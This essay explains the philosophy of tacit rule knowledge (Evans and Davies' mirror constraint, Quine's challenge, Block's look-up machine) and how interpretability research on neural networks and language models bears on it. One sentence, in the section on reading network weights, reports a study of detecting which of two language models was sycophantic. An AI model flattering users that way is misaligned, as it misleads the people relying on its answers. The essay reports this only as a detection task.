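# When a system tacitly knows a rule: the causal-systematicity criterion and its test in neural networks

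## Conforming to a rule and tacitly knowing it

Tacit knowledge of a rule is knowledge that guides what someone does even though they cannot state the rule. Linguists and philosophers of language use the idea to explain how people speak and understand languages whose grammar they could not write down. The idea is controversial because a rule can fit someone's behaviour perfectly and still play no part in producing it. In work published from 1981 onwards, the philosophers Gareth Evans and Martin Davies proposed looking at the causes inside a speaker to tell whether the speaker tacitly knows a rule or merely conforms to it. More recently, philosophers have asked the same question about artificial neural networks, the learning programs behind today's language models. Researchers can inspect and alter the inside of a network far more freely than a human brain.

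The modern debate goes back to linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky claimed that every speaker of a language has internalised a generative grammar, a system of explicit rules that assigns a structure to each of the language's infinitely many sentences. He thought that speakers are not aware of most of these rules and could not become aware of them, and that what they report about their own language may be wrong. He drew a comparison with the study of vision, where a theory has to explain what people see and the mechanisms behind it, but not what they say about what they see and why. Their statements may still be useful and even compelling evidence.

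Chomsky called this knowledge tacit and treated it as a standard for judging linguistic tests. A test for where one word ends and the next begins, for example, is worth something only if its results agree with the tacit knowledge of native speakers in the clear cases. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the same phrase for the practical know-how of a person who can ride a bicycle or recognize a face but cannot explain how. Perhaps nobody can put such a skill fully into words, whereas a linguist can in principle write down the content of Chomsky's tacit knowledge as rules.

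### Three relations to a rule

A person or machine conforms to a rule when their behaviour fits the pattern the rule requires, whatever produces that behaviour. This is the weakest relation they can have to a rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives the example of a cyclist who rounds a corner without falling off. A complicated set of equations correctly describes her movements, but she does not need to know the equations to keep her balance, and most cyclists could not write them down.

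Explicit knowledge is much stronger than conformity to a rule. The knower can put it into words when asked, as when somebody names Chicago as the largest city in Illinois. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes an expert system such as Cyc as the nearest counterpart in a machine. Cyc's programmers stored its rules as written statements, and the system retrieves the right one each time it produces an answer, so people can read the rule and the system also uses it.

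Tacit knowledge, as Evans and Davies understand it, falls between conforming to a rule and knowing it explicitly. A system tacitly knows a rule when an inner state or process is a shared cause of all the behaviour that the rule covers. The system need not be able to state the rule, but something inside it must correspond to the rule and help produce the behaviour. Budding points out that if a system tacitly knows a rule, one can predict what will happen when somebody alters a particular part of the system. If one knows only that the system conforms to the rule, one can predict its answers but does not know which part to alter to change them.

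One can reasonably question whether such a state is knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davies himself listed three ways it differs from ordinary knowledge. It is inaccessible to consciousness, it involves concepts that the knower possesses only tacitly, and the knower cannot use it in reasoning, combining it with other things she knows to draw new conclusions. An English speaker, for example, may form passive sentences without having the concept of a passive.

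Chomsky insisted that a generative grammar is not a model of a speaker or a hearer, and that the derivation of a sentence in the grammar does not show the steps by which anyone produces or understands it. This leaves open what would have to be true inside a speaker for her to have internalised one grammar and not another. Evans and Davies tried to answer that question.

Checking whether people's behaviour fits a rule is not enough to show that they tacitly know it, for two reasons.

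First, people can know a rule and break it, so conformity is not necessary for tacit knowledge. Chomsky separated competence, the speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the speaker's use of it. Recorded speech is full of false starts, slips and changes of plan in mid-sentence, but nobody concludes from these that the speaker lacks the rules. Limited memory also affects performance. Most hearers struggle to follow one of Chomsky's examples, a sentence with the subject "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out". Yet this phrase is built by the same rules as ordinary relative clauses. The students recognised the boy, and the boy pointed out the man. The phrase is hard to follow because one relative clause sits in the middle of another. Chomsky suggested that a hearer has a procedure for analysing each kind of phrase, and finds it hard to start a procedure again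 while it is still running. If that is right, the hearer has the rule but runs out of capacity to apply it.

Conforming to a rule is also not sufficient for tacitly knowing it, as the cyclist example suggests. Budding describes an image classifier, studied by Lapuschkin and colleagues in 2019, that correctly labelled pictures of horses by relying on a watermark found on all the horse pictures in its training data. The test pictures came from the same collection, so its answers on them did not reveal the problem. The classifier conformed to the rule "if the picture shows a horse, answer 'horse'" without using the horse itself. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme version, a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up every remark in a table of all possible exchanges.

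Philosophers now also apply the distinction between competence and performance to language models. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) treat a model's success on a test as evidence of competence that further facts can overturn, since the test items may have been in its training data or the model may be relying on a shallow regularity in them. Failure is also inconclusive, because it can have causes unrelated to the capacity being tested.

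### One language, two sets of rules

Even if the behaviour is flawless and everyone agrees that some rule lies behind it, it may still be unclear which rule. Budding imagines a network that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. It conforms to the pair of rules "pointy ears, so cat" and "floppy ears, so dog", but it conforms equally well to "slitted pupils, so cat" and "round pupils, so dog". Testing the network on a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would help, because the two pairs of rules classify that animal differently.

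Evans devised an example in which no unusual case is available. His language has ten names, 'a' to 'j', and ten predicates, 'F' to 'O'. Each sentence joins one predicate to one name, so there are one hundred sentences, and the speaker understands them all. The name 'a' stands for John and 'b' for Harry; 'F' means bald and 'G' means happy.

A theory of meaning for this language, in the style that the philosopher Donald Davidson made popular, starts from assumptions called axioms and derives from them the truth condition of each sentence, that is, the circumstances in which the sentence is true. Theorists can choose the axioms in more than one way, and *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a blog post on Evans and his critics, sets out the standard options.

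The list theory has one hundred axioms, one for each sentence. Two of them are:

- 'Fa' is true if and only if John is bald.
- 'Fb' is true if and only if Harry is bald.

The twenty-axiom theory has one axiom for each word, ten for the names and ten for the predicates. Two of them are:

- 'a' denotes John.
- A sentence that joins 'F' to a name is true if and only if the person whom the name denotes is bald.

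Now take the sentence 'Fa'. In the list theory there is nothing to derive, because its truth condition is itself an axiom. In the twenty-axiom theory the derivation has a few steps:

1. 'Fa' joins the predicate 'F' to the name 'a'.
2. By the axiom for 'F', 'Fa' is therefore true if and only if the person whom 'a' denotes is bald.
3. By the axiom for 'a', that person is John.
4. So 'Fa' is true if and only if John is bald.

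The result is the same, and nothing in the reasoning depended on the choice of sentence. Take any name *n*, which denotes some person *p*, and any predicate *P*, which is true of whoever has some feature *f*. From the two axioms for these words it follows that '*Pn*' is true if and only if *p* has *f*, and the list theory contains exactly that statement among its hundred axioms. Since every sentence consists of one name and one predicate, the two theories agree on the whole language. They are equivalent rule sets: different sets of rules that yield the same results for every case in question. (There are others. One can take the combining of name and predicate out of the predicate axioms and give it an axiom of its own, which makes a twenty-one-axiom theory, again with the same hundred results.)

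The theories differ in their derivational structure, meaning which axioms are used to derive which sentences. In the twenty-axiom theory, the derivations of 'Fa' and 'Fb' share the axiom for 'F', and those of 'Fa' and 'Ga' share the axiom for 'a'. Each axiom contributes to ten sentences, and each sentence depends on two axioms. In the list theory, no two sentences share an axiom. The twenty-axiom theory is also far more compact, and adding an eleventh name would require only one new axiom, compared with ten in the list theory.

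The twenty-axiom theory is an economical description of the language, but its economy does not show that the speaker knows it. Somebody could have learned the hundred sentences one at a time from a phrasebook, without noticing that the ones containing 'a' are all about John. Her verdicts on the sentences would match those of a speaker who had put them together from their parts, so the verdicts leave open which axioms, if any, a speaker knows. The philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that this question had a right answer, while Evans and Davies answered that the causes of a speaker's understanding must mirror the derivations in the theory.

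### Neural networks in brief

The same puzzle arises for machines that learn. A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples instead of following instructions someone wrote for it. It consists of layers of many simple units joined by connections, each with a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. A unit multiplies each value it receives by the connection's weight, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the total and passes on the result, which is called its activation. In a trained network, the weights normally stay fixed while the activations depend on the input.

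Even a single unit in a neural network can conform to a rule that nobody has written into it. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and both weights are 1. The unit subtracts 1.5 from the weighted sum and outputs 1 if the result is above zero, and 0 otherwise. The result is 0.5 when both inputs are on and −0.5 when only one is, so the unit conforms to the rule "answer yes only if both are present". If it subtracted 0.5 instead, it would conform to "answer yes if either is present". In both cases, the unit contains only the two weights and the number it subtracts, not a statement of the rule.

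In a real network, nobody chooses the weights. Millière and Buckner explain that during training, an algorithm measures the network's error on an example, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over millions or billions of examples. Engineers design this process but not the mechanisms it produces, and Sharkey, Batson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that engineers almost never understand those mechanisms.

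A language model is a large network of this kind that learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Budding uses the example input "The Eiffel Tower is in". The first layer turns each token into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. A stack of blocks then revises these lists in turn. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from other tokens according to their relevance, and a multilayer perceptron, made of units like the one above, which processes the result further. The final layer gives a probability for every possible next token, ideally with "Paris" as the most probable. Chatbots are then trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

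In general, no single unit in a neural network stands for Paris, and no single weight stands for a rule of grammar. Networks use distributed representations, in which a pattern over many units codes each item and each of those units also helps code other items. Sharkey and colleagues review attempts to find a natural unit of analysis. Single units respond to several unrelated features, and so do attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer. Some representations seem to span several layers. The weights determine everything the network does, but they do not correspond one to one to its rules, so someone reading them has no obvious place to start.

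This needed no qualification until November 2026. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra the raw weights of small networks. Astra recognised from 17,253 weights, without using tools, that one network played the video game Breakout. They also gave it the middle blocks of three small language models, with 7.2 million weights each. According to *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), an attempt to replicate the work with Anthropic's model Claude, Astra identified the language of the training text every time and listed exactly the attention heads that do copying.

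Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, is more sceptical. He gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each. Claude's arithmetic on the first and last layers was good, but Ahmed found no sign that it followed the computation in between. When he renumbered the outputs of a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures of animals and vehicles, Claude still picked out which four outputs belonged together, but it named them by the usual numbering and got all four names wrong. These were mostly single runs with a different model, and Ahmed does not take them to refute the earlier results. He does note that, in those results, Astra could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic. It could do so once it was able to inspect their attention patterns, which arise only when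 a model runs.

When we recognise that a network plays Breakout, we learn what its behaviour conforms to. The list of copying heads comes closer to describing a mechanism. But a network that had learned Evans's hundred sentences might have stored them one by one or built them from twenty parts, and knowing what task the network performs is not enough to tell us which.

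## The case for judging by behaviour alone

If two sets of rules give the same result for every sentence, what could make one of them the speaker's own? In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) put this question to Chomsky with a story about Danish schoolboys. The boys at one school learn English from an old-fashioned grammar modelled on Latin, and those at another use a more streamlined grammar by the linguist Otto Jespersen. Quine assumes that the two grammars allow exactly the same sentences, though he admits that the real ones differ in places. The boys all end up sounding alike.

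In Quine's terms, both grammars *fit* the speech of all the boys, because both describe it correctly. Fitting is the same as conformity. But each grammar *guides* only half of the boys, since Quine held that a rule guides people's behaviour only if they know the rule and can state it. Neither grammar guides native English speakers, except for the few rules they remember from school. Chomsky's tacit knowledge would have to lie between fitting and guiding, because speakers would heed rules they cannot state. Quine wanted to know what heeding such rules could mean.

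### Quine's demand for evidence

Quine accepted that speakers have some unconscious habit of building sentences out of parts, since they can produce an unlimited number of sentences and so cannot have learned each one separately. He doubted Chomsky's further claim that a speaker has one grammar rather than another that allows the same sentences. If any rival grammar would be absurdly complicated, he argued, linguists can choose the simplest grammar that fits, as they always have, without supposing anything about the speaker's mind. Chomsky's claim therefore matters only where there are two manageable grammars to choose from.

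Suppose one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, and another divides it into A and BC. Asking a native speaker which parts are real doesn't help, because the linguist needs a test of what counts as a real part before he can interpret her answer. Quine thought less direct tests might do better, such as looking at which transformations of a sentence, or inferences from it, speakers are disposed to make. If a speaker readily turns "John saw Mary" into "What John did was see Mary", for example, that is some reason to think she treats "saw Mary" as a unit.

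Quine challenged anyone who credits a speaker with one grammar rather than an equivalent one to give evidence for that choice. He accepted as evidence only the speaker's dispositions to behave in observable ways in observable circumstances.

Davies accepted the demand. He and Evans require a shared inner cause, which gives the claim of tacit knowledge a definite content and determines what the evidence must be about. It also allows for a case between merely fitting a rule and being guided by one that the speaker can state. Quine described guiding as a matter of cause and effect, but also required that the speaker be able to state the rule. He gave no argument that a rule can be among the causes of what people do only if they can state it.

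Davies rejected the restriction. If the claim is about causes, anything that bears on those causes is evidence, including how speakers learn and lose words and what goes on in their brains. Quine's own example of a disposition, solubility in water, supports Davies. Chemists explain sugar's solubility by its molecular structure, and they can study that structure in ways other than dissolving sugar.

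Quine's restriction would leave nothing to investigate in Evans's language. The language has only a hundred sentences, so there are no others to transform them into, and none of them need follow from any other. Philosophers still disagree about whether Quine or Chomsky won the original exchange. King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, reports a general view that Chomsky answered Quine's criticisms. King argues that he did not, but that generative grammar can survive them.

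### Behaviour first, for language models

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that behaviour still has to come first, even for language models, whose internals researchers can inspect. They write about beliefs, desires and intentions rather than rules, and they object to a common way of looking for such states. Researchers pick out an inner state and check whether it has the features that beliefs are supposed to have: they are mostly true, fit together, turn up across different subjects and guide what the system does. If it does, they conclude that it is a belief.

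The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read some property off a model's activations, such as whether the input sentence is true. Friedman and Duede's main complaint is that a probe's success has too many possible explanations. A defence lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. Like belief, acceptance guides action and has to be fairly consistent, so an inner state could have every feature on the list and still not be a belief. Philosophers distinguish the two by changing the situation, since beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptances vary with what is at stake. A probe's ability to sort true sentences from false ones does not show how the state would respond to such changes.

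Friedman and Duede raise a similar problem about intentions. When Anthropic's model Claude writes a rhyming couplet, it may settle on one closing word while an alternative rhyme still influences the line. The philosopher Iwan Williams took this as a reason to doubt that the inner state is an intention like ours, because intentions involve commitment. Friedman and Duede reply that people often carry out one plan while keeping another open in case it fails. The second rhyme's influence is therefore compatible with Claude having an intention like ours or lacking one.

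Their model for a better approach comes from neuroscience. Some fish sense objects in the dark by producing an electric field, and they adjust their signals to avoid jamming one another. Researchers had mapped this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. The researchers realised only after watching the fish catch prey that such broad signals are mostly communication, whereas prey produce narrow ones. They then applied narrow signals and found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

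Friedman and Duede propose treating a language model as a participant in conversation and observing its behaviour while varying the prompts, the available tools, the earlier conversation, and the model's training or standing instructions. Researchers should aim for severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis were false. In one study that Friedman and Duede cite, Geng and colleagues asked models for their views on questions such as banning single-use plastics, and had them choose between single-use and reusable utensils. After the models had read about or debated the subject, both their stated views and their choices shifted. This finding is useful whether or not the models have beliefs.

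These are good reasons to study behaviour before interpreting an inner state, but not to study behaviour alone. Friedman and Duede grant that work on mechanisms may produce important results, and watching the fish's behaviour led researchers to a mechanism. Behavioural tests can also fall short of Friedman and Duede's own standard of severe testing. The phrasebook learner of Evans's language doesn't use the twenty axioms, yet she would pass every behavioural test of whether she does, so none of those tests is severe.

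### Block's look-up machine

One could still say that a perfect behavioural record is all that knowledge of a language amounts to. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, quotes Michael Dummett's claim that a Martian or robot that behaved like a speaker in the essential ways would have as much right as a human to be credited with implicit knowledge of the correct theory of meaning, however different its internal mechanisms. Block's own target was a similar view of intelligence, on which it is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. His machine has that capacity for any conversation of up to an hour:

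1. Programmers consider every string of sentences that somebody could type in an hour. There are finitely many, because English has finitely many words.
2. They record each string that reads as a conversation in which at least one party replies sensibly, perhaps in the way that Block's Aunt Bertha would.
3. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
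4. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It carries on in this way until the hour is up.

According to Block, the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because programmers thought of all its clever replies. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced. He does not have to claim that every intelligent being works as humans do, only that at least one way of producing the right behaviour does not count as intelligent.

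The case counts at least as strongly against a behavioural criterion for tacit knowledge of a rule. The machine's replies conform to the rule that plural subjects take plural verbs, but each reply comes from its own recorded string, and no part of the machine corresponds to the rule. Block also describes a version that stores the strings as a tree, in which conversations with the same opening share a branch. The sharing depends on the opening words, not on the grammar.

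Hanoch Ben-Yami argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not because of the nature of its inner processes. Even if he is right about intelligence, his argument does not help with the phrasebook learner, whose linguistic behaviour is faultless.

A more common reply is that nobody could build the machine. Block does the calculation himself, starting from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense (a figure Block calls arbitrary) and an hour's conversation takes a hundred sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings of sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that the view he attacks is about what intelligence is, so the machine need only be logically possible to refute it.

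That answer works against a definition, but we usually want to know about systems that exist, and for them the size of the table matters. Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not literally machines of Block's kind, since they produce new text and can memorise only so much. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated the limit at about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-family models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. If the same rate holds for larger models, one would need about 280 trillion parameters to store a single bit for each of Block's 10¹⁵ sentences, and far more to store whole conversations.

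Morris and colleagues measured this capacity on random data, which contain no regularities to exploit. So if a model answers correctly on far more cases than it could store one by one, it must be exploiting something that the cases have in common. This inference from behaviour to inner structure can rule out a plain list, but it can't identify what the cases have in common, because a few hundred overlapping rules of thumb would also save a great deal of space. It also doesn't help with small domains, where a model could store every case. Matching each of Evans's hundred sentences to one of a hundred truth conditions takes about 660 bits, which would fit into fewer than 200 parameters at the measured capacity.

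The table also stops working when the hour is over. Block replies that people have limits too, and that no human could pass a test lasting five hundred years. One can object that a person's *language mechanisms* could go on indefinitely, given unlimited memory and continued interest. Block agrees, but points out that the objector is now distinguishing between mechanisms inside the speaker, which a behaviourist cannot do. Nor can a behaviourist require that the system avoid a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, because that is a condition on the inner process.

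### What new test items can settle

New test items can separate two hypotheses when they predict different answers for some possible input. Millière and Buckner give the example "The keys to the cabinet", where a model that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun should continue with "is", and a model that follows the grammatical rule should continue with "are". Researchers can also control a model's training data. Models trained only on text in which the subject and verb are adjacent still get the agreement right in new sentences where many words separate them, which a model that had only stored its training sentences could not do.

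A model that adds correctly can sometimes fail when only the objects being counted change. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) report in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that the early language model GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but answered ten in all three trials with three chickens, two ducks and four geese. They infer that it used different procedures for the two sums. The errors show only that its answers did not conform to the rule for addition, since a single adding procedure that received the wrong numbers would also produce them.

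If two hypotheses agree on every possible input, however, no further test item can distinguish them, and this happens in real networks. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained thirty small networks to report whether a sequence of six binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones. There are only 64 such sequences, and all thirty networks reached perfect accuracy. The researchers then looked for the smallest group of units that carried the answer, meaning that replacing their activations with those from another input usually made the output follow that input. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. The networks therefore differed in mechanism in a way that their answers do not reveal, though this does not yet show that they used different rules.

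Kumar and colleagues found a difference much closer to the one between Evans's theories. In a toy case, they compared two networks that take the position of a point in a picture and return its colour, so the finished picture shows everything the network does. Both draw practically the same, nearly symmetrical skull. Users of the website Picbreeder had bred one network over many generations by choosing pictures they liked, and the researchers trained the other to copy its output. The two halves of the skull depend largely on the same weights in the bred network, whereas in the copy the symmetry appears only in the last layer. Asking either network for more points would not have exposed this difference. But when the researchers changed single weights, the bred skull usually stayed symmetrical, while the copy's two sides stopped matching.

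## Evans's and Davies's requirement that inner causes mirror the derivation

In 1981 Evans defined tacit knowledge using a difference like the one between the two skull networks. If a speaker tacitly knows the twenty-axiom theory, their understanding of sentences that share a word has a common inner cause, which is missing in a speaker who has memorised a hundred sentences separately. Davies later extended the idea to any process with inputs and outputs, and worked out what evidence would bear on it.

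Evans did not think that speakers *believe* the axioms, for a reason that Wright (1986) sets out in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*. Someone who believes that a substance is poisonous can use that belief for many purposes, such as avoiding the substance, keeping it away from her family, or building up resistance by taking tiny daily doses. Whatever corresponds to the axiom for 'a' inside a speaker serves only to help her work out what sentences containing 'a' mean. Evans therefore treated tacit knowledge of a theory as a set of dispositions, one for each word.

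### A disposition for each word

Evans defined the dispositions for names and for predicates separately. In the formulas below, K means "the speaker tacitly knows that", ↔ means "if and only if", and → means "if so, then". The sign Π means "whatever expression one puts in place of" the letter that follows it. A speaker tacitly knows that 'a' denotes John if and only if she has a disposition of this form:

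> (ΠΦ)(ΠΨ): K(a thing satisfies Φ ↔ it is Ψ) and she hears 'Φa' → she judges that ('Φa' is true ↔ John is Ψ)

Φ stands for a predicate of Evans's language and Ψ for an English one. When the speaker hears 'a' with any predicate she tacitly knows, she is ready to judge that the resulting sentence is true if and only if John has the feature that predicate stands for. For example, if Φ is 'F' and Ψ is "bald", and she tacitly knows that 'F' applies to bald things, then when she hears 'Fa' she will judge that it is true if and only if John is bald.

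The definition for a predicate runs the other way. She tacitly knows that a thing satisfies 'F' if and only if it is bald, provided she has a disposition of this form:

> (Πx)(Πα): K(α denotes x) and she hears 'Fα' → she judges that ('Fα' is true ↔ x is bald)

Here α stands for any name in Evans's language and x for an English name. When she hears 'F' combined with a name she tacitly knows, she is disposed to judge that the sentence is true if and only if the bearer of that name is bald. Substituting 'a' for α and "John" for x gives the same judgement about 'Fa' as before.

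Knowledge of a name cannot be defined without mentioning knowledge of predicates, nor knowledge of a predicate without mentioning knowledge of names. Evans accepted this, but Wright objects that it makes the account circular.

As they stand, the definitions are too easy to satisfy. The phrasebook learner also judges that 'Fa' is true if and only if John is bald, and she gets the other nine sentences with 'a' right. She makes the judgement that the definition requires for every predicate substituted for Φ. If having a disposition only means that such conditionals are true of her, then she has all twenty dispositions and tacitly knows all twenty axioms, and tacit knowledge is no different from conformity.

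Evans avoided this by taking dispositions in what he called a "full-blooded" sense, in which sugar's solubility is whatever state of the sugar makes it dissolve. Crediting a speaker with the disposition for 'a' then means claiming that a single state inside her produces all ten of her judgements about sentences with 'a'. The phrasebook learner has no such state, because ten separate memories produce her ten judgements.

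This turns the claim that someone knows the twenty axioms into a claim about the number of causes and how they overlap:

- The speaker has twenty states, one for each name and one for each predicate.
- Two of these states take part in producing her understanding of any given sentence. For 'Fa', they are the state for 'F' and the state for 'a'.
- Each state takes part in producing her understanding of ten sentences.

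Each of the hundred sentences depends on two of the twenty states, and each state underlies ten sentences. 'Fa' is therefore causally related to the nine other sentences that contain 'a' and the nine others that contain 'F', because it shares a state with each of them. It shares no state with the remaining 81. The list theory would be true of a speaker only if she had a hundred states, each underlying a different single sentence.

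### The mirror constraint

Davies turned Evans's count into a general requirement, the mirror constraint. Wherever the derivations of several results from a theory share an axiom or rule, the system's production of those results must share a causal common factor, and the pattern of shared causes must match the pattern of shared axioms and rules. The constraint applies to more than names and predicates. If a richer language has the word 'and', for example, the derivations for all sentences containing 'and' share an axiom, so a speaker who tacitly knows that axiom must have a single state that helps her understand all those sentences.

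A theory can fail to match a speaker in two ways. The twenty-axiom theory is wrong about the phrasebook learner because its derivations share axioms, but her understanding of different sentences has no shared cause. The list theory is wrong about a speaker who puts sentences together from their words because it has no shared axioms to correspond to the shared causes of her understanding.

In 1990 Davies stated the condition without reference to theories of meaning, as a property of processes. Budding quotes his definition, and one can apply it in three steps:

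1. Take several pairs of inputs and outputs that fit a common pattern.
2. Ask whether the passage from input to output has the same causal explanation in each case, and whether that explanation corresponds to the pattern.
3. If a single "component mechanism or processor" mediates all of them as a causal common factor, the process is causally systematic relative to that pattern.

Both halves of the second step matter. A speaker's heartbeat is a cause of her understanding all ten sentences that contain 'a'. But it is equally a cause of her understanding the ninety that don't, and of her digestion, and nothing about it corresponds to the fact that the ten are all about John.

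According to Budding, Davies also held that a system can be said to tacitly know a rule only if its inputs and outputs represent something. A sieve treats all small stones alike for a single reason, the size of its holes. But it doesn't tacitly know a rule about small stones, because the stones don't represent anything.

Causal systematicity is relative to a pattern, so a process can have it for some patterns and lack it for others. Suppose a speaker learned Evans's predicates as separate words but never noticed that the same names recur with different predicates. She has a single state for 'F', which she applies to ten unanalysed labels, and she learned a new set of labels for each predicate. Her understanding is causally systematic relative to the pattern "sentences with 'F' are about being bald", but not relative to the pattern "sentences with 'a' are about John". Of the twenty axioms,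 she tacitly knows only the ten for predicates.

### Syst and List learn to read

Davies's second example is about reading aloud. It uses 125 three-letter strings, each made of a consonant, a vowel and another consonant, with five possible letters in each position. Fifteen letter-sound rules, five for each position, determine how to pronounce all the strings. One rule is that the pronunciation of a string beginning with B begins with /b/. This rule applies to 25 strings, because B can be followed by any of five vowels and then any of five consonants. Each of the other fourteen rules also applies to 25 strings.

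Two readers, Syst and List, pronounce all 125 strings correctly, so a listener could not tell them apart by hearing them read aloud. Syst uses the rules. When she sees 'BAM', her state for initial B contributes /b/, her state for A contributes the vowel, and her state for final M contributes /m/. List has memorised the pronunciation of each string as a whole. He has a separate state for each, and the one for 'BAM' plays no part when he reads 'BAN'.

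Syst and List differ in what they can read when their knowledge is incomplete. Suppose each has so far learned only 'BAM' and 'DEN'. From these, Syst has picked up six rules, for initial B and D, for the vowels A and E, and for final M and N. The rules cover eight strings, since each of the three positions has two options. She has already met two of these strings and can read the other six without further teaching: 'BAN', 'BEM', 'BEN', 'DAM', 'DAN' and 'DEM'. List can read only the two strings he has learned.

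The gap grows quickly if each new string has a new letter in each of its three positions. Syst can read 27 strings after learning three, and 64 after four. After five she has all fifteen rules and can read all 125 strings, 120 of which she has worked out for herself, while List can read only five.

Forgetting reverses the advantage. List loses only one string when she forgets one item. If Syst forgets the rule for initial B, she loses all 25 strings that begin with B and keeps the other 100. She can't lose 'BAM' alone, because each rule it depends on is also needed for 24 other strings. If she forgets the rules for both initial B and the vowel A, she loses 45 strings rather than 50, because five strings depend on both rules.

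A third reader is partly systematic. She has a rule for each of the five initial letters but has memorised the 25 possible endings, such as '-AM' and '-EN', as wholes, which gives her thirty states. She uses each initial-letter rule to read 25 strings and each ending to read five. Once she has learned 'BAM' and 'DEN', she can read 'BEN' and 'DAM', but not 'BAN', whose ending is new to her. If she forgets '-AM', she can no longer read the five strings that have it. She tacitly knows the rules for initial letters but not those for vowels and final consonants, although her reading conforms to all fifteen. To distinguish her from Syst, an experimenter has to test which new strings she can read, not only whether she can read *some*.

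### Evidence from learning, loss and revision

The same reasoning gives predictions for Evans's language. Wright reports that Evans thought a satisfactory account of the speaker's neurophysiology would decide between the theories, but that there could be strong evidence before such an account existed. The first kind of evidence comes from learning. A speaker who knows the twenty axioms should understand new sentences if she has met their words in other sentences. For example, if she has learned 'Fb' and 'Ga', she should also understand 'Fa' and 'Gb'. In general, a speaker who has learned *m* names and *n* predicates should understand *m* × *n* sentences. If someone adds an eleventh name and teaches her one sentence with it, she should immediately understand nine more.

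The second kind of evidence comes from loss through forgetting, disease or injury. A speaker who knows the twenty axioms should not lose 'Fa' by itself. If the state for 'a' fails, she should lose all ten sentences containing 'a', and likewise for 'F'. If both states fail, she should lose nineteen sentences, since 'Fa' belongs to both groups.

Davies added evidence from cases where a speaker changes her mind about what something means. Suppose she has taken 'a' to be John's name and then learns that 'Fa' is true if and only if John's brother James is bald. If she uses a single state for 'a' to understand ten sentences, and she revises that state, she should now take all ten to be about James. A speaker with a separate state for each sentence would correct her understanding of 'Fa' but still take 'Ga' to be about John.

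The table gives the number of sentences that each change should affect, including the predictions of the twenty-one-axiom theory.

| Change in the speaker | List theory | Twenty-axiom theory | Twenty-one-axiom theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| She learns one sentence containing an eleventh name | 1 gained | 10 gained | 10 gained |
| She loses the state for one axiom | 1 lost | 10 lost | 10 lost, or all 100 if it is the combining axiom |
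| She revises the state for one axiom | 1 changed | 10 changed | 10 changed, or all 100 if it is the combining axiom |

None of this evidence is conclusive, and evidence from learning is perhaps the easiest to explain away. A bright phrasebook learner might notice that the sentences with 'a' she has studied so far are all about John, work out by analogy what 'Ga' must mean, and add it to her list. She would understand new sentences in the pattern that the twenty axioms predict, but a separate state would still underlie her understanding of each one. How someone learned an ability is a guide to its present causes, but those causes can also change afterwards. Syst may learn the fifteen rules, practise for years, and end up recognising every string at a glance, as List does.

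*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* describes a case, devised by Davies, in which loss is misleading. A speaker has the list theory in her head, with its hundred statements stored in a memory of ten rows and ten columns. The memory cells need two kinds of nutrient, one flowing along the rows, which correspond to names, and the other down the columns, which correspond to predicates. A blockage in the row for 'a' starves its ten cells, and the speaker loses exactly the ten sentences containing 'a'. She never had a state that concerned John in particular, only ten statements about him that shared a supply line, but she now looks like someone who has forgotten that 'a' denotes John.

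The problem, according to Davies, is that the nutrients are not sensitive to the information in the cells. The row for 'a' would get the same nutrient even if its ten cells held ten telephone numbers. When this speaker learns that 'Fa' is about James, she changes the content of one cell, and the supply line does not change the other nine. Revision is therefore better evidence than loss. A change that spread through all the sentences with 'a' would better support the claim that a state carries the information about whom 'a' denotes.

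The blog post questions whether revision is immune to a similar trick, and such a trick is not hard to construct. The speaker with the hundred cells could have an extra device that detects corrections. Whenever she overwrites "John" with "James" in one cell, the device makes the same replacement along the rest of the row, so her revisions come in tens. Yet when she hears 'Fa' or 'Ga', only the cell for that sentence is at work. The device may itself embody the information that the ten sentences concern the same man, but it is idle while she is understanding sentences, and the mirror constraint is about what produces her understanding.

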